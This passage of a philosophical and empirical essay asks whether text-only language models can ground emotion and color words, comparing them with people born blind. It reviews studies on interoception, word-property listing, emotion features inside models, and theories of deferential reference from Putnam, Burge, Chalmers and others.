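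On Barrett's theory, a text-only model's lack of a heartbeat is serious. On Rolls's theory, the more serious lack is that nothing matters to the model. Blind people have a heartbeat, and things matter to them, so they differ from the model on both theories.

### Where blind and sighted people feel emotions

Blind people might still differ from sighted people in how they connect emotions with the body, because they can't see other people's faces and posture. Giraud and colleagues tested this by telephone with 126 Italians. Interviewers named 15 states, including anger, shame and serenity, and asked participants where in the body they felt each one, encouraging them to recall times they had felt it. The answers covered 14 areas, such as the head, the hands and the stomach.

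For each group, the researchers counted how often people linked each state with each area, which gave 15 × 14 = 210 counts. The counts of any two groups correlated above .79, so people reported feeling emotions in much the same places whether or not they could see.

They then compared the counts with Italian word vectors. If the vectors for "anger" and "hands" are close, the word statistics predict that people feel anger in their hands. These predictions matched every group's answers to some degree:

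| Group | People | Correlation with word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 31 | .29 |
| Blind from birth | 31 | .38 |
| Lost all sight later | 32 | .37 |
| Visually impaired | 32 | .40 |

All three groups with impaired sight matched the word statistics significantly better than the sighted group did, though the differences are small. In a second analysis, which adjusted for people mentioning some emotions and body parts more than others, only the people blind from birth differed reliably from the sighted group. The visually impaired group, which had the highest correlation in the first analysis, no longer differed at all.

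Giraud and colleagues conclude that blind people rely more on language to make up for the faces they can't see. That would make them a little more like a text-only model, even for emotion. But the match could also come from bodily feeling. People presumably coined phrases such as "butterflies in the stomach" because they had felt something there, so someone who notices her own body especially well might agree with such phrases without having learned anything from them.

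The size of the correlations matters more for the comparison than the difference between .38 and .29. A correlation of .38 means that word vectors account for about 14 percent of the variation in the congenitally blind group's answers, while the sighted group's answers account for at least 62 percent. So blind and sighted people share a good deal that these vectors do not capture, and the obvious candidate is that they all have bodies. Some of the agreement may arise simply because everyone tends to name the same few body parts. A modern language model would also probably predict the answers better than simple word vectors do.

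Even fairly recent models can misjudge where in the body people feel sensations. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* compared people's responses to 347 pictures with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which accept images. The models mostly agreed with people about which emotions go with beauty, such as joy and admiration. But people felt more in the upper abdomen when a picture was beautiful, and most of the models' answers did not reflect this. The models linked beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. When people found a picture more arousing, they reported stronger sensations only in the lower abdomen, while many of the models' answers put stronger sensations all over the body.

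This is a harder test than rating words, because few people could predict that beauty is associated with feeling in the upper abdomen, and few writers mention it. The human pattern appeared only when researchers combined more than 500 people's reports of what they felt while looking.

### Blind people's sense of their own heartbeat

Blind people may even be better than sighted people at sensing their own bodies. Stroh, Radziun and colleagues (2024), in *Blind individuals' enhanced ability to sense their own heartbeat*, asked 23 congenitally blind and 23 sighted adults to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. Sighted participants wore blindfolds. There were six trials, which lasted between 25 and 50 seconds, and a sensor on the finger recorded the true number. The score for each trial was

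1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats.

A person who counts 30 of 40 heartbeats scores 1 − 10/40, or .75. Blind participants averaged .74 and sighted participants .62. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence or self-reported body awareness, so the blind participants seem to have been more accurate without knowing it. Blind participants with a thicker visual cortex tended to count better, but the sighted group showed no such relation.

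This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Most of the blind participants had also taken part in an earlier study that found the same advantage, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers also excluded two blind people, who scored −.13 and −1.18, under a rule set in advance. Including them would lower the blind average to about .63, almost the same as the sighted average. However, the researchers compared ranks, which two extreme scores affect much less than they affect an average. People can also score fairly well on this task by estimating how much time has passed and guessing a normal heart rate.

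Giraud and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Compared with sighted people, congenitally blind people felt pain from heat at lower temperatures, and blind people rated gentle touch as more pleasant. There is no sign that blindness weakens bodily feeling, so a blind speaker's use of "fear" can't show what someone could learn about fear without a body.

### What models mention when nobody asks about feelings

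Models do very well when asked directly about the emotional content of words. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate English words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Its ratings correlated with people's at .89 to .93. The correlation was lower, at .79, for arousal, which is the more bodily side of emotion. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also came close to people's ratings when Xu and colleagues had them rate words for interoception.

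Chlapanis and colleagues also studied what models mention without such a prompt. They took the English translations of 293 abstract nouns from a German study and asked 21 models to list four properties of each, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". One of the 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then sorted all the answers into four categories: things people can sense (like "hug"), social properties ("friends"), inner states ("joy") and purely verbal associations ("sun").

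The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and other inner states far less often. They mentioned things people can sense, and social situations, about as often as people did.

The researchers also measured whether models gave each kind of property for the same words as people did. For each of the four categories, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the correlations. Suppose inner states make up 50 percent of people's answers for "grief", 30 percent for "holiday" and 10 percent for "theory". A model with shares of 25, 15 and 5 percent would mention inner states half as often, but its correlation would be 1. A low correlation means that the model mentions inner states for the wrong words, which is a separate failing from mentioning too few.

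A second experiment used the words and instructions from Kelly and colleagues' study, in which people give five clues to help a partner guess a word. The models did poorly in both experiments, and much better when they rated words on dimensions such as color, emotion and morality:

| Task | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | .38 | .97 |
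| Listing properties of 235 abstract words | .37 | .92 |
| Listing properties of 119 concrete words | .53 | .92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | .76 | .87 |

On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating and 32 percent when listing, so differences in the words tested explain at most part of the gap between the tasks.

Newer and larger models were no better at listing. The best score on the German nouns came from Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model from 2024, while GPT-5.4 scored .30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored .26. Training on images did not seem to help either, since the text-only Qwen3 8B scored .37 and its image-trained counterpart scored .27.

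The models evidently have much of the relevant information, since they can produce it when someone names the dimension, but they don't use it as people do when describing a word freely. Most of the blind participants in the study by Connolly and colleagues could name the colors of fruit but did not use color to group the fruit. The models seem to treat emotion a little as those participants treated color, as something they can report but seldom draw on. If so, a model describing "grief" is more like a blind person thinking about a banana's color than a blind person thinking about grief.

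The experiments do not establish that the models neglect inner states because they have none. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models matched people moderately better before developers trained them to follow instructions. Those earlier versions have no bodies either, so some of the gap may come from training a model to be an assistant. This comparison is imperfect because the earlier versions needed examples in the prompt, which could have influenced their answers.

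Emotion doesn't explain all of the gap, because the best model was far below the human level even for concrete words. The human figures come from comparing people who did the same task under the same conditions, with the same scorers. A model might lose points just for writing its lists in a different style. The researchers checked one possible cause by scoring three models' answers by hand, but this changed the average correlation by only about .01.

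The inner-state category also includes motives and decisions, not just bodily feelings, and an answer such as "pounding heart" could be classed as something people can sense instead. So the models' shortage of inner-state answers doesn't directly show a shortage of interoceptive ones.

Testing congenitally blind people could help settle what causes the gap. If they listed properties of the same words, Barrett's and Rolls's theories both suggest that they would name about as many emotions and inner states as sighted people do. If they named far fewer, that would suggest that the task depends on something other than having a body and feelings.

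### Emotion representations inside models

A model has no heart or stomach, but something else might serve the same function as interoception does in people. The most discussed candidate is the model's internal representations of emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in the internal vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, much as subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction for temperature.

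Chlapanis and colleagues used a similar method on two smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family:

1. They collected sentences that end in a particular noun, such as one about friends who jump out of the dark on your birthday because they have planned a "surprise".
2. They removed the last word and recorded which internal features were active when the model was about to produce it.
3. They kept the features that were active for at least five nouns of the same kind, such as nouns for inner states.
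4. They checked whether each feature was more active for words that people rate as more emotional.

One feature in the smaller model correlated at .65 with human ratings of inner states. It was most active for words for emotions and motives, both pleasant and unpleasant. When the researchers held such a feature at a high level, the share of inner states in the model's lists rose by about nine percentage points.

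The best argument for treating such features as a stand-in is that they affect what a model does. In people, fear is partly a state that is caused by threats and makes people more cautious. If a threatening prompt activates a pattern inside a model, and that pattern makes the model's answers more cautious, then the pattern plays part of fear's role. On a theory such as Rolls's, which defines emotions by their causes and effects, this is at least a start toward a stand-in.

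But a model needs to represent fear just to predict what a frightened character will say next, and a novelist can represent a character's fear while calm. To show that a model has fear of its own, researchers would need to distinguish it from the fear the model represents in a character. For example, they could test whether its internal pattern for fear responds differently to a threat against the model's own task than to a threat against someone in a story.

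The features are also hard to treat as a replacement for interoception. The model learned them from text, so they belong with the concepts, the third of Barrett's ingredients, and can't also be the sensations those concepts are applied to. The features Chlapanis and colleagues found are not very specific either, and some respond to words that have little to do with the category.

### Access to a model's own internal states

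A model might also have something like interoception if it can detect its own internal states. When a language model computes the next word, it uses the vectors it computed for earlier words as well as the words themselves. Some information about its own processing is therefore available to it in a form other than text. This fits the idea that a sense conveys information without describing it.

It is hard to tell whether a model's reports about itself use this information. Its training text contains many statements by people that they feel anxious, so a model can produce the same sentence without detecting anything. A better test is to change an internal state directly, without hinting at the change in the text, and ask the model whether anything is unusual. If it names the altered state more often than chance, and could not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output, its report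 must depend on the state itself.

Even a model that passed this test would be doing something closer to noticing its own thoughts than to noticing its heartbeat. People feel hunger, breathlessness and pain, which signal that the body is short of something or damaged, but they do not feel their neurons firing. A model's internal vectors do not run low, and nothing happens to the model whatever values they take. But interoceptive feelings also help people report, compare and name their internal states, and a model with reliable access to its own states might do some of that. It might learn to use "uncertain" for a state it can detect, which would connect that word to something other than words. It is much harder to see what state would do the same for "nauseous".

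### A robot body with something to regulate

Unlike a text-only model, a robot could run short of things its body needs. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, describe interoception as part of how the brain regulates the body. On their account, the brain predicts what the body's internal state should be, and reflexes bring the body into line with the prediction. Sensing the heart and stomach is then part of staying alive, rather than just a way to get information about the body.

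A simple version for a robot might regulate battery charge. If the target is 80 percent and the charge has fallen to 20, the error is 60 points, and the robot stops other tasks to look for a charger. After it charges to 70 percent, the error is 10, and the 50-point drop in error can act as a reward that makes the robot more likely to return to that charger. If a language model controlled the robot, it could connect "hungry" with the large error and "relief" with the sudden drop.

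This is the most promising of the three candidates because it satisfies both theories of emotion. The error is a state of the robot's own body, as Barrett's theory requires, and reducing it is a reward, as Rolls's theory requires. The connection would not have to come from text. Even if the robot's sensors reported the charge to the language model in typed words, the robot's own battery would cause those words, which is not true of the words in a novel.

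One objection is that a thermostat also regulates temperature, yet nobody thinks it understands "warm". This isn't decisive, because a language model, unlike a thermostat, has many concepts to connect with such readings. A stronger objection is that battery charge replaces very little of what a body feels. Connell and colleagues' list of interoceptive sensations includes heartbeat, breath, hunger, thirst, muscle tension, itch and several kinds of pain, and people learn which combinations go with which emotions. A robot with two or three regulated quantities could tell "hungry" from "hot", but probably not "dread" from "excitement".

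A model that regulated a quantity would no longer be text-only, so its success would support the view that emotion words need more than text. Regulating a quantity also does not guarantee feeling, just as Harnad's robot with cameras and hands might recognize objects without feeling anything.

To ground "grief", the robot would need something it could lose. It might regulate its closeness to a particular person as it regulates its charge, searching when she is away and settling when she returns. If she died, the error would stay high whatever the robot did. That comes close to Rolls's description of grief as the loss of a reward that no action can bring back. A person born blind can experience that state, while a text-only model has only been trained on descriptions of it.

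## Taking over reference from other speakers

A text-only model learned "grief" from the words of people who have grieved. Everybody learns some words this way, from speakers more familiar with what the words describe. Many philosophers think such a word can refer to the right thing even if its user could not recognize it. They call it deference when someone uses a word with the meaning that speakers who know the thing better give it. Unlike analogy or bodily feeling, deference seems to require no relevant experience.

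### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Hilary Putnam gave the standard example in 1975, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells it. Many people can't tell elms from beeches and believe the same things about both trees. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers use the word for whatever tree experts use it for.

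In 1979, Tyler Burge made a similar point about a word that its user knows fairly well. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years. When his thigh begins to ache, he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong. He had a false belief about arthritis. If he had meant some broader ailment by the word, the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

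Burge then imagines the same man, with the same aches and the same history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes his. There he would be right about his thigh, but he would not be talking about arthritis. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word. *Technohybridism* (2026) concludes that if Putnam and Burge are right, many of the facts that matter to meaning are social facts.

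Someone born blind can use color words in this way. The blind participant who thought that polar bears are black was mistaken, which was possible only because the participant's word "black" refers to black. A blind speaker also responds to correction as Burge's patient does. If a friend tells her that the sweater she called red is green, she takes it back rather than insisting that it is red in her own sense of the word.

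The parallel with elms isn't perfect, because a botanist could teach most people to tell the trees apart, but no lesson would let a blind person see red. However, physicists can refer to quarks, which nobody can see.

A text-only model's use of "red" looks similar to a blind person's, since the model got the word from people who use it for the color. If the model outputs "ripe tomatoes are blue", readers will call that false. But it seems that only a thinker can defer to other speakers, and some philosophers doubt that anything without senses could think.

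### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defends the possibility of thinking without senses in several steps:

1. Many critics of language models assume that a being can think only if it has, at some time, been able to sense. Chalmers calls this the sense-thought thesis.
2. Imagine a "pure thinker", which thinks but has never had any sense, or even mental imagery. It might, for example, prove that there are infinitely many primes.
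3. This seems coherent, and whatever seems coherent is possible unless something rules it out. Chalmers finds nothing convincing that does.
4. So the sense-thought thesis is false as a claim about all possible thinkers.
5. Now let the being receive and produce language as well. This "pure thinker/talker" is a closer match for a language model, and it can think about much more.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. One could object that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, or that all thought depends on a body or on links to the environment. Chalmers replies that *some* thought plausibly depends on these things, but that each objection requires *all* thought to depend on them, and the evidence for that is poor.

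Another possibility is that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H₂O. What the imagined being does would then only resemble thinking. Chalmers calls it "schminking" and doubts that the difference would matter much. His reply is reasonable for arithmetic but less reassuring for deferring to other speakers, which might require whatever schminking lacks.

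The table shows which concepts Chalmers thinks each being could have. The last column applies the same standard to a person born blind.

| Concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker | Person born blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two", "cause", "I" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Obama", "water" | Only by description | Yes | Yes |
| "Red" | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| "Painful" | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| "Walking" | Partly | Partly | Yes |

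A pure thinker could think of Barack Obama only as whoever has certain characteristics. A thinker/talker that reads "Obama is from Hawaii" can think about Obama himself, because he is one of the causes of the sentence.

Chalmers adapts another of Putnam's examples. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the clear liquid in the lakes is a substance called XYZ rather than H₂O. Two thinker/talkers could be physically identical, yet "water" would refer to H₂O for the one on Earth and to XYZ for the one on Twin Earth.

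"Red" is different, because part of the concept seems to come from seeing the color. Chalmers compares the thinker/talker to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use "red" knowledgeably and defer to people outside the room, but she doesn't fully grasp the concept.

In his slides for the same lecture, *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) compares the pure thinker to a red-green colorblind person who understands redness only through its structure. The comparison works for "red" but not for "painful", because colorblind people have felt pain.

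None of this is an argument that any existing model thinks. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses would not prevent it.

### Is text input a sense?

Even if text input counts as a sense, as it does on Chalmers's broad definition, it gives a model direct access only to text. The model could use "that" for a sentence it has just received, as a sighted person uses "that" for a cup across the table. But if someone writes "that person is hungry", the model could only take over the writer's reference to the person. Text input might therefore directly ground "comma" and "misspelled", but not "red".

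The answer is less clear if the text encodes a picture. A program can write out a photograph as a list of numbers giving each pixel's color, and a text-only model can process the list. Image-trained models also receive pictures as numbers, so the processing may be much the same. Chalmers tentatively leans toward thinking that a text-only model could have sensory representations when it processes such lists.

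If that is right, the cause of an input matters more than its format. A camera's numbers depend on what is in front of it, but a novelist can describe a sunset on a cloudy day. Text-only models learn mainly from what people chose to write, so even if a camera's numbers count as a sense, these models would have little of that sense.

### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer even if the model has no senses. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. He has read only one line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof.

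The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Suppose a model learns from the same line and outputs the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen answer the common objection that the model has only the shapes of words, which don't determine what the words refer to. They reply that its input consists of "forms with particular histories of referential use". Luke can't inspect the history of "Peano" either, and he doesn't need to. They think whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They find the usual reasons for denying that it belongs weak, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

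Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

Izzy, though imaginary, is a much better human parallel for a text-only model than Helen Keller. But he still has a heartbeat and presumably gets hungry, and his message sounds like a wish. People may accept him as a fellow speaker because they assume that he wants things and means what he writes. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require sight, hearing or touch, but weaker evidence about a system that may not want or mean anything.

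### The octopus and the catapult

The octopus that taps the castaways' cable prompts the opposite intuition. It comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, who argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) gives their definition of meaning as

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of things speakers might intend to communicate. Meaning is thus a set of pairs, such as the word "coconut" together with the intention to talk about a coconut. The octopus receives only the expressions, so it has nothing to pair them with.

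Bender and Koller also predicted that the castaways would eventually expose the octopus, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult, which it would not know how to answer. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarizes the prediction as the claim that complicated questions would reveal a shallow understanding. The prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. However, the argument from the definition does not depend on this prediction.

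Bender and Koller deny that a system could learn how words relate to things by studying text, but Mandelkern and Linzen note that their own question is whether the system's words refer to things, whatever it has learned. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke could not say who Peano was. Likewise, the octopus might know nothing about coconuts and still send a signal that refers to them.

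*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers another reply, that the patterns in text converge on the same structure as those in images, sounds and brain signals. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks text contains too little information about the world. But it doesn't show that the octopus's signals refer, because two things can share a structure without either referring to the other.

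Specialists have disagreed about the broader question of whether a model trained only on text can understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense.

### Does deference need an intention?

The octopus may not know that its signals are language, which is partly why it is hard to accept that they refer to anything. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the view that reference depends on a word's history, thought that a speaker must intend to use a name in the same way as the people they learned it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, their "Napoleon" does not refer to the emperor.

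Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use Kripke's condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. They don't demand a conscious decision. A child can satisfy the condition without being able to say what a convention is, as long as the right concept explains why the child uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such lightweight intention may be necessary, and leave open whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they do not, for three main reasons:

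1. A model has the same vector for "bat" whether the word stands for the animal or for sports equipment, so the vector can't settle which one the model means.
2. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.
3. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language.

The argument about "bat" applies only to the vector a model starts with. As the model processes a sentence, it adjusts each vector to fit the context, so "bat" ends up with one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket.

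The argument from training is also doubtful. Chalmers compares training to evolution, which favored reproduction but produced abilities that go far beyond it. The point about proteins is more serious, because even a perfect record of how tokens relate would not by itself include an intention to use them as English speakers do.

Some philosophers try to explain reference without intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that a system's word can refer to whatever mainly caused the information the system received with that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score might be talking about Muhammad Ali. This is less of a problem for color words, because most uses of "red" are about the same range of colors.

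Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to copying machines. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think a model's output can likewise inherit meaning from its training text, because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that it is sensitive only to statistical patterns that happen to go along with intelligibility. If the training text had the same statistics but came from people whose language had English grammar and very different meanings, the model would have learned the same thing and produced the same output. They conclude that readers supply the meaning of a model's output, much as a passerby might read a sentence into a trail left by ants.

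A blind speaker easily meets Kripke's condition. When she asks which of two scarves is red, she wants to know which one other people call red. If deference requires an intention, she can take over the reference of "red" from them, but a text-only model may not be able to.

### What could tie a model's vectors to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection in a model's internal states, without requiring an intention to defer. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, they give two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

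1. The state carries information about that thing, however indirectly, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or training favored the state because it carried that information.

Smoke meets only the first condition, so it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain meet both, because they respond to edges and evolution favored them for doing so. This gives them a function, so a response when there is no edge is an error.

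Text carries information about the world because people write about what they see and do. The second condition is harder for a model to meet, since the immediate goal of its first stage of training is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage, in which the model is rewarded for answers that people judge to be accurate, among other things. Suppose an internal state helps a model answer that ripe tomatoes are red. On their account, training can preserve that state because tomatoes really are red, and if the state later leads the model to call them blue, the model has misrepresented tomatoes.

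They suggest more cautiously that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned only from written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its vectors that represented whether each square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. When they changed a square from the opponent's to the player's own inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules and few kinds of pieces, and ordinary text is much messier.

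The later stage of training also has a weakness, because raters reward what they believe. If they all wrongly thought that some fish was blue, training would favor "blue". For tomatoes, their beliefs match the facts, so it is hard to tell whether a state's function is to track tomatoes or what raters will approve. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters believe tomatoes are red because tomatoes are red. They also allow that a model's states may represent features of the world that don't match human concepts, so a state that helps produce the word "red" might not stand for exactly what people mean by it.

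On their account, adding senses would not automatically help. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds. Its words would have rich links to sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting recordings. Whether its states were about the world would depend on what training had selected them to do.

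### What the blind speaker gains by meeting people and things

Most people depend on other speakers for what "enriched uranium" refers to, as completely as a model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that depending on a chain of other speakers doesn't prevent reference. They add that a text-only model differs substantially from people because it depends on such chains for all its words. A blind speaker depends on them for "red", but not for "tomato", "hot" or "cup".

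The blind speaker's contact with tomatoes doesn't seem to affect whether she can refer to red. Luke can refer to Peano without having met him, and someone who has never been near a beech can still refer to beeches. Face-to-face conversation doesn't seem necessary either, because Luke got Peano's name from a line of text. Harnad argues that a model has no grounded words with which to learn others from definitions, but his argument is about understanding, so it doesn't rule out borrowed reference. Somebody in the community must be able to recognize red, but sighted people can do that for both the blind speaker and the model.

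Being open to correction may matter more. When the blind speaker learns that her sweater is green, she describes it differently the next day. A chatbot may accept a correction for the rest of a conversation, but the network itself normally doesn't change unless developers later train it on the exchange. Still, its training consisted of an enormous number of corrections, some of them about facts. So a model does respond to other people's usage, though mostly through its developers, and it is hard to see why their role alone would stop its words from referring.

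Contact does affect one kind of reference. The blind speaker can hold a cup and ask, "Is this red?" "This" refers to the cup because she is holding it, and "red" refers to red because she defers to the person she is asking. She can therefore find out the color of a cup that nobody has described. A text-only model can ask about a particular cup only after someone has mentioned it.

Apart from such cases, meeting people and things mainly gives her a richer understanding. Chalmers calls a grasp that rests on deference partial, and a partial grasp can vary in degree. A model may know the colors of more animals than she does, but she has felt the heat and embarrassment that people connect with red. The case that her words refer is also stronger, because nobody doubts that she can intend to use a word as others do.

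### Referring to grief

"Grief" can also refer by deference to other speakers. Suppose a child who has never lost anyone says that grief is always over by bedtime. An adult will tell her she is wrong, and she is wrong about grief, not right about some milder feeling of her own. If models' words refer at all, a model that outputs the same sentence is also wrong about grief.

Referring to a feeling correctly doesn't make either of them feel it. People can also have a feeling without a word for it. Laura Bridgman, for example, remembered being afraid before she learned the word "fear".

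Chalmers mentions Zoe, a character invented by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. She is a mathematical genius with no sensory experience, no pleasure or pain, and no emotions. Zoe once had sensory experiences, but we can imagine someone who has been without feeling from birth and has read thousands of letters from bereaved people. That person could refer to grief, predict who will feel it and write a tactful note to a widow, but would not know what the widow's grief feels like.

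Deference also depends on who the better-placed speakers are. Botanists know beeches and doctors know arthritis because of their training, but people learn what grief feels like by grieving, as a blind adult who has lost a parent has done. She might still accept a psychologist's view that what she went through later was depression rather than grief, so having a feeling doesn't guarantee using the right word for it. She and the model both depend on sighted people for "red", while the model and the child depend on people like her for "grief".
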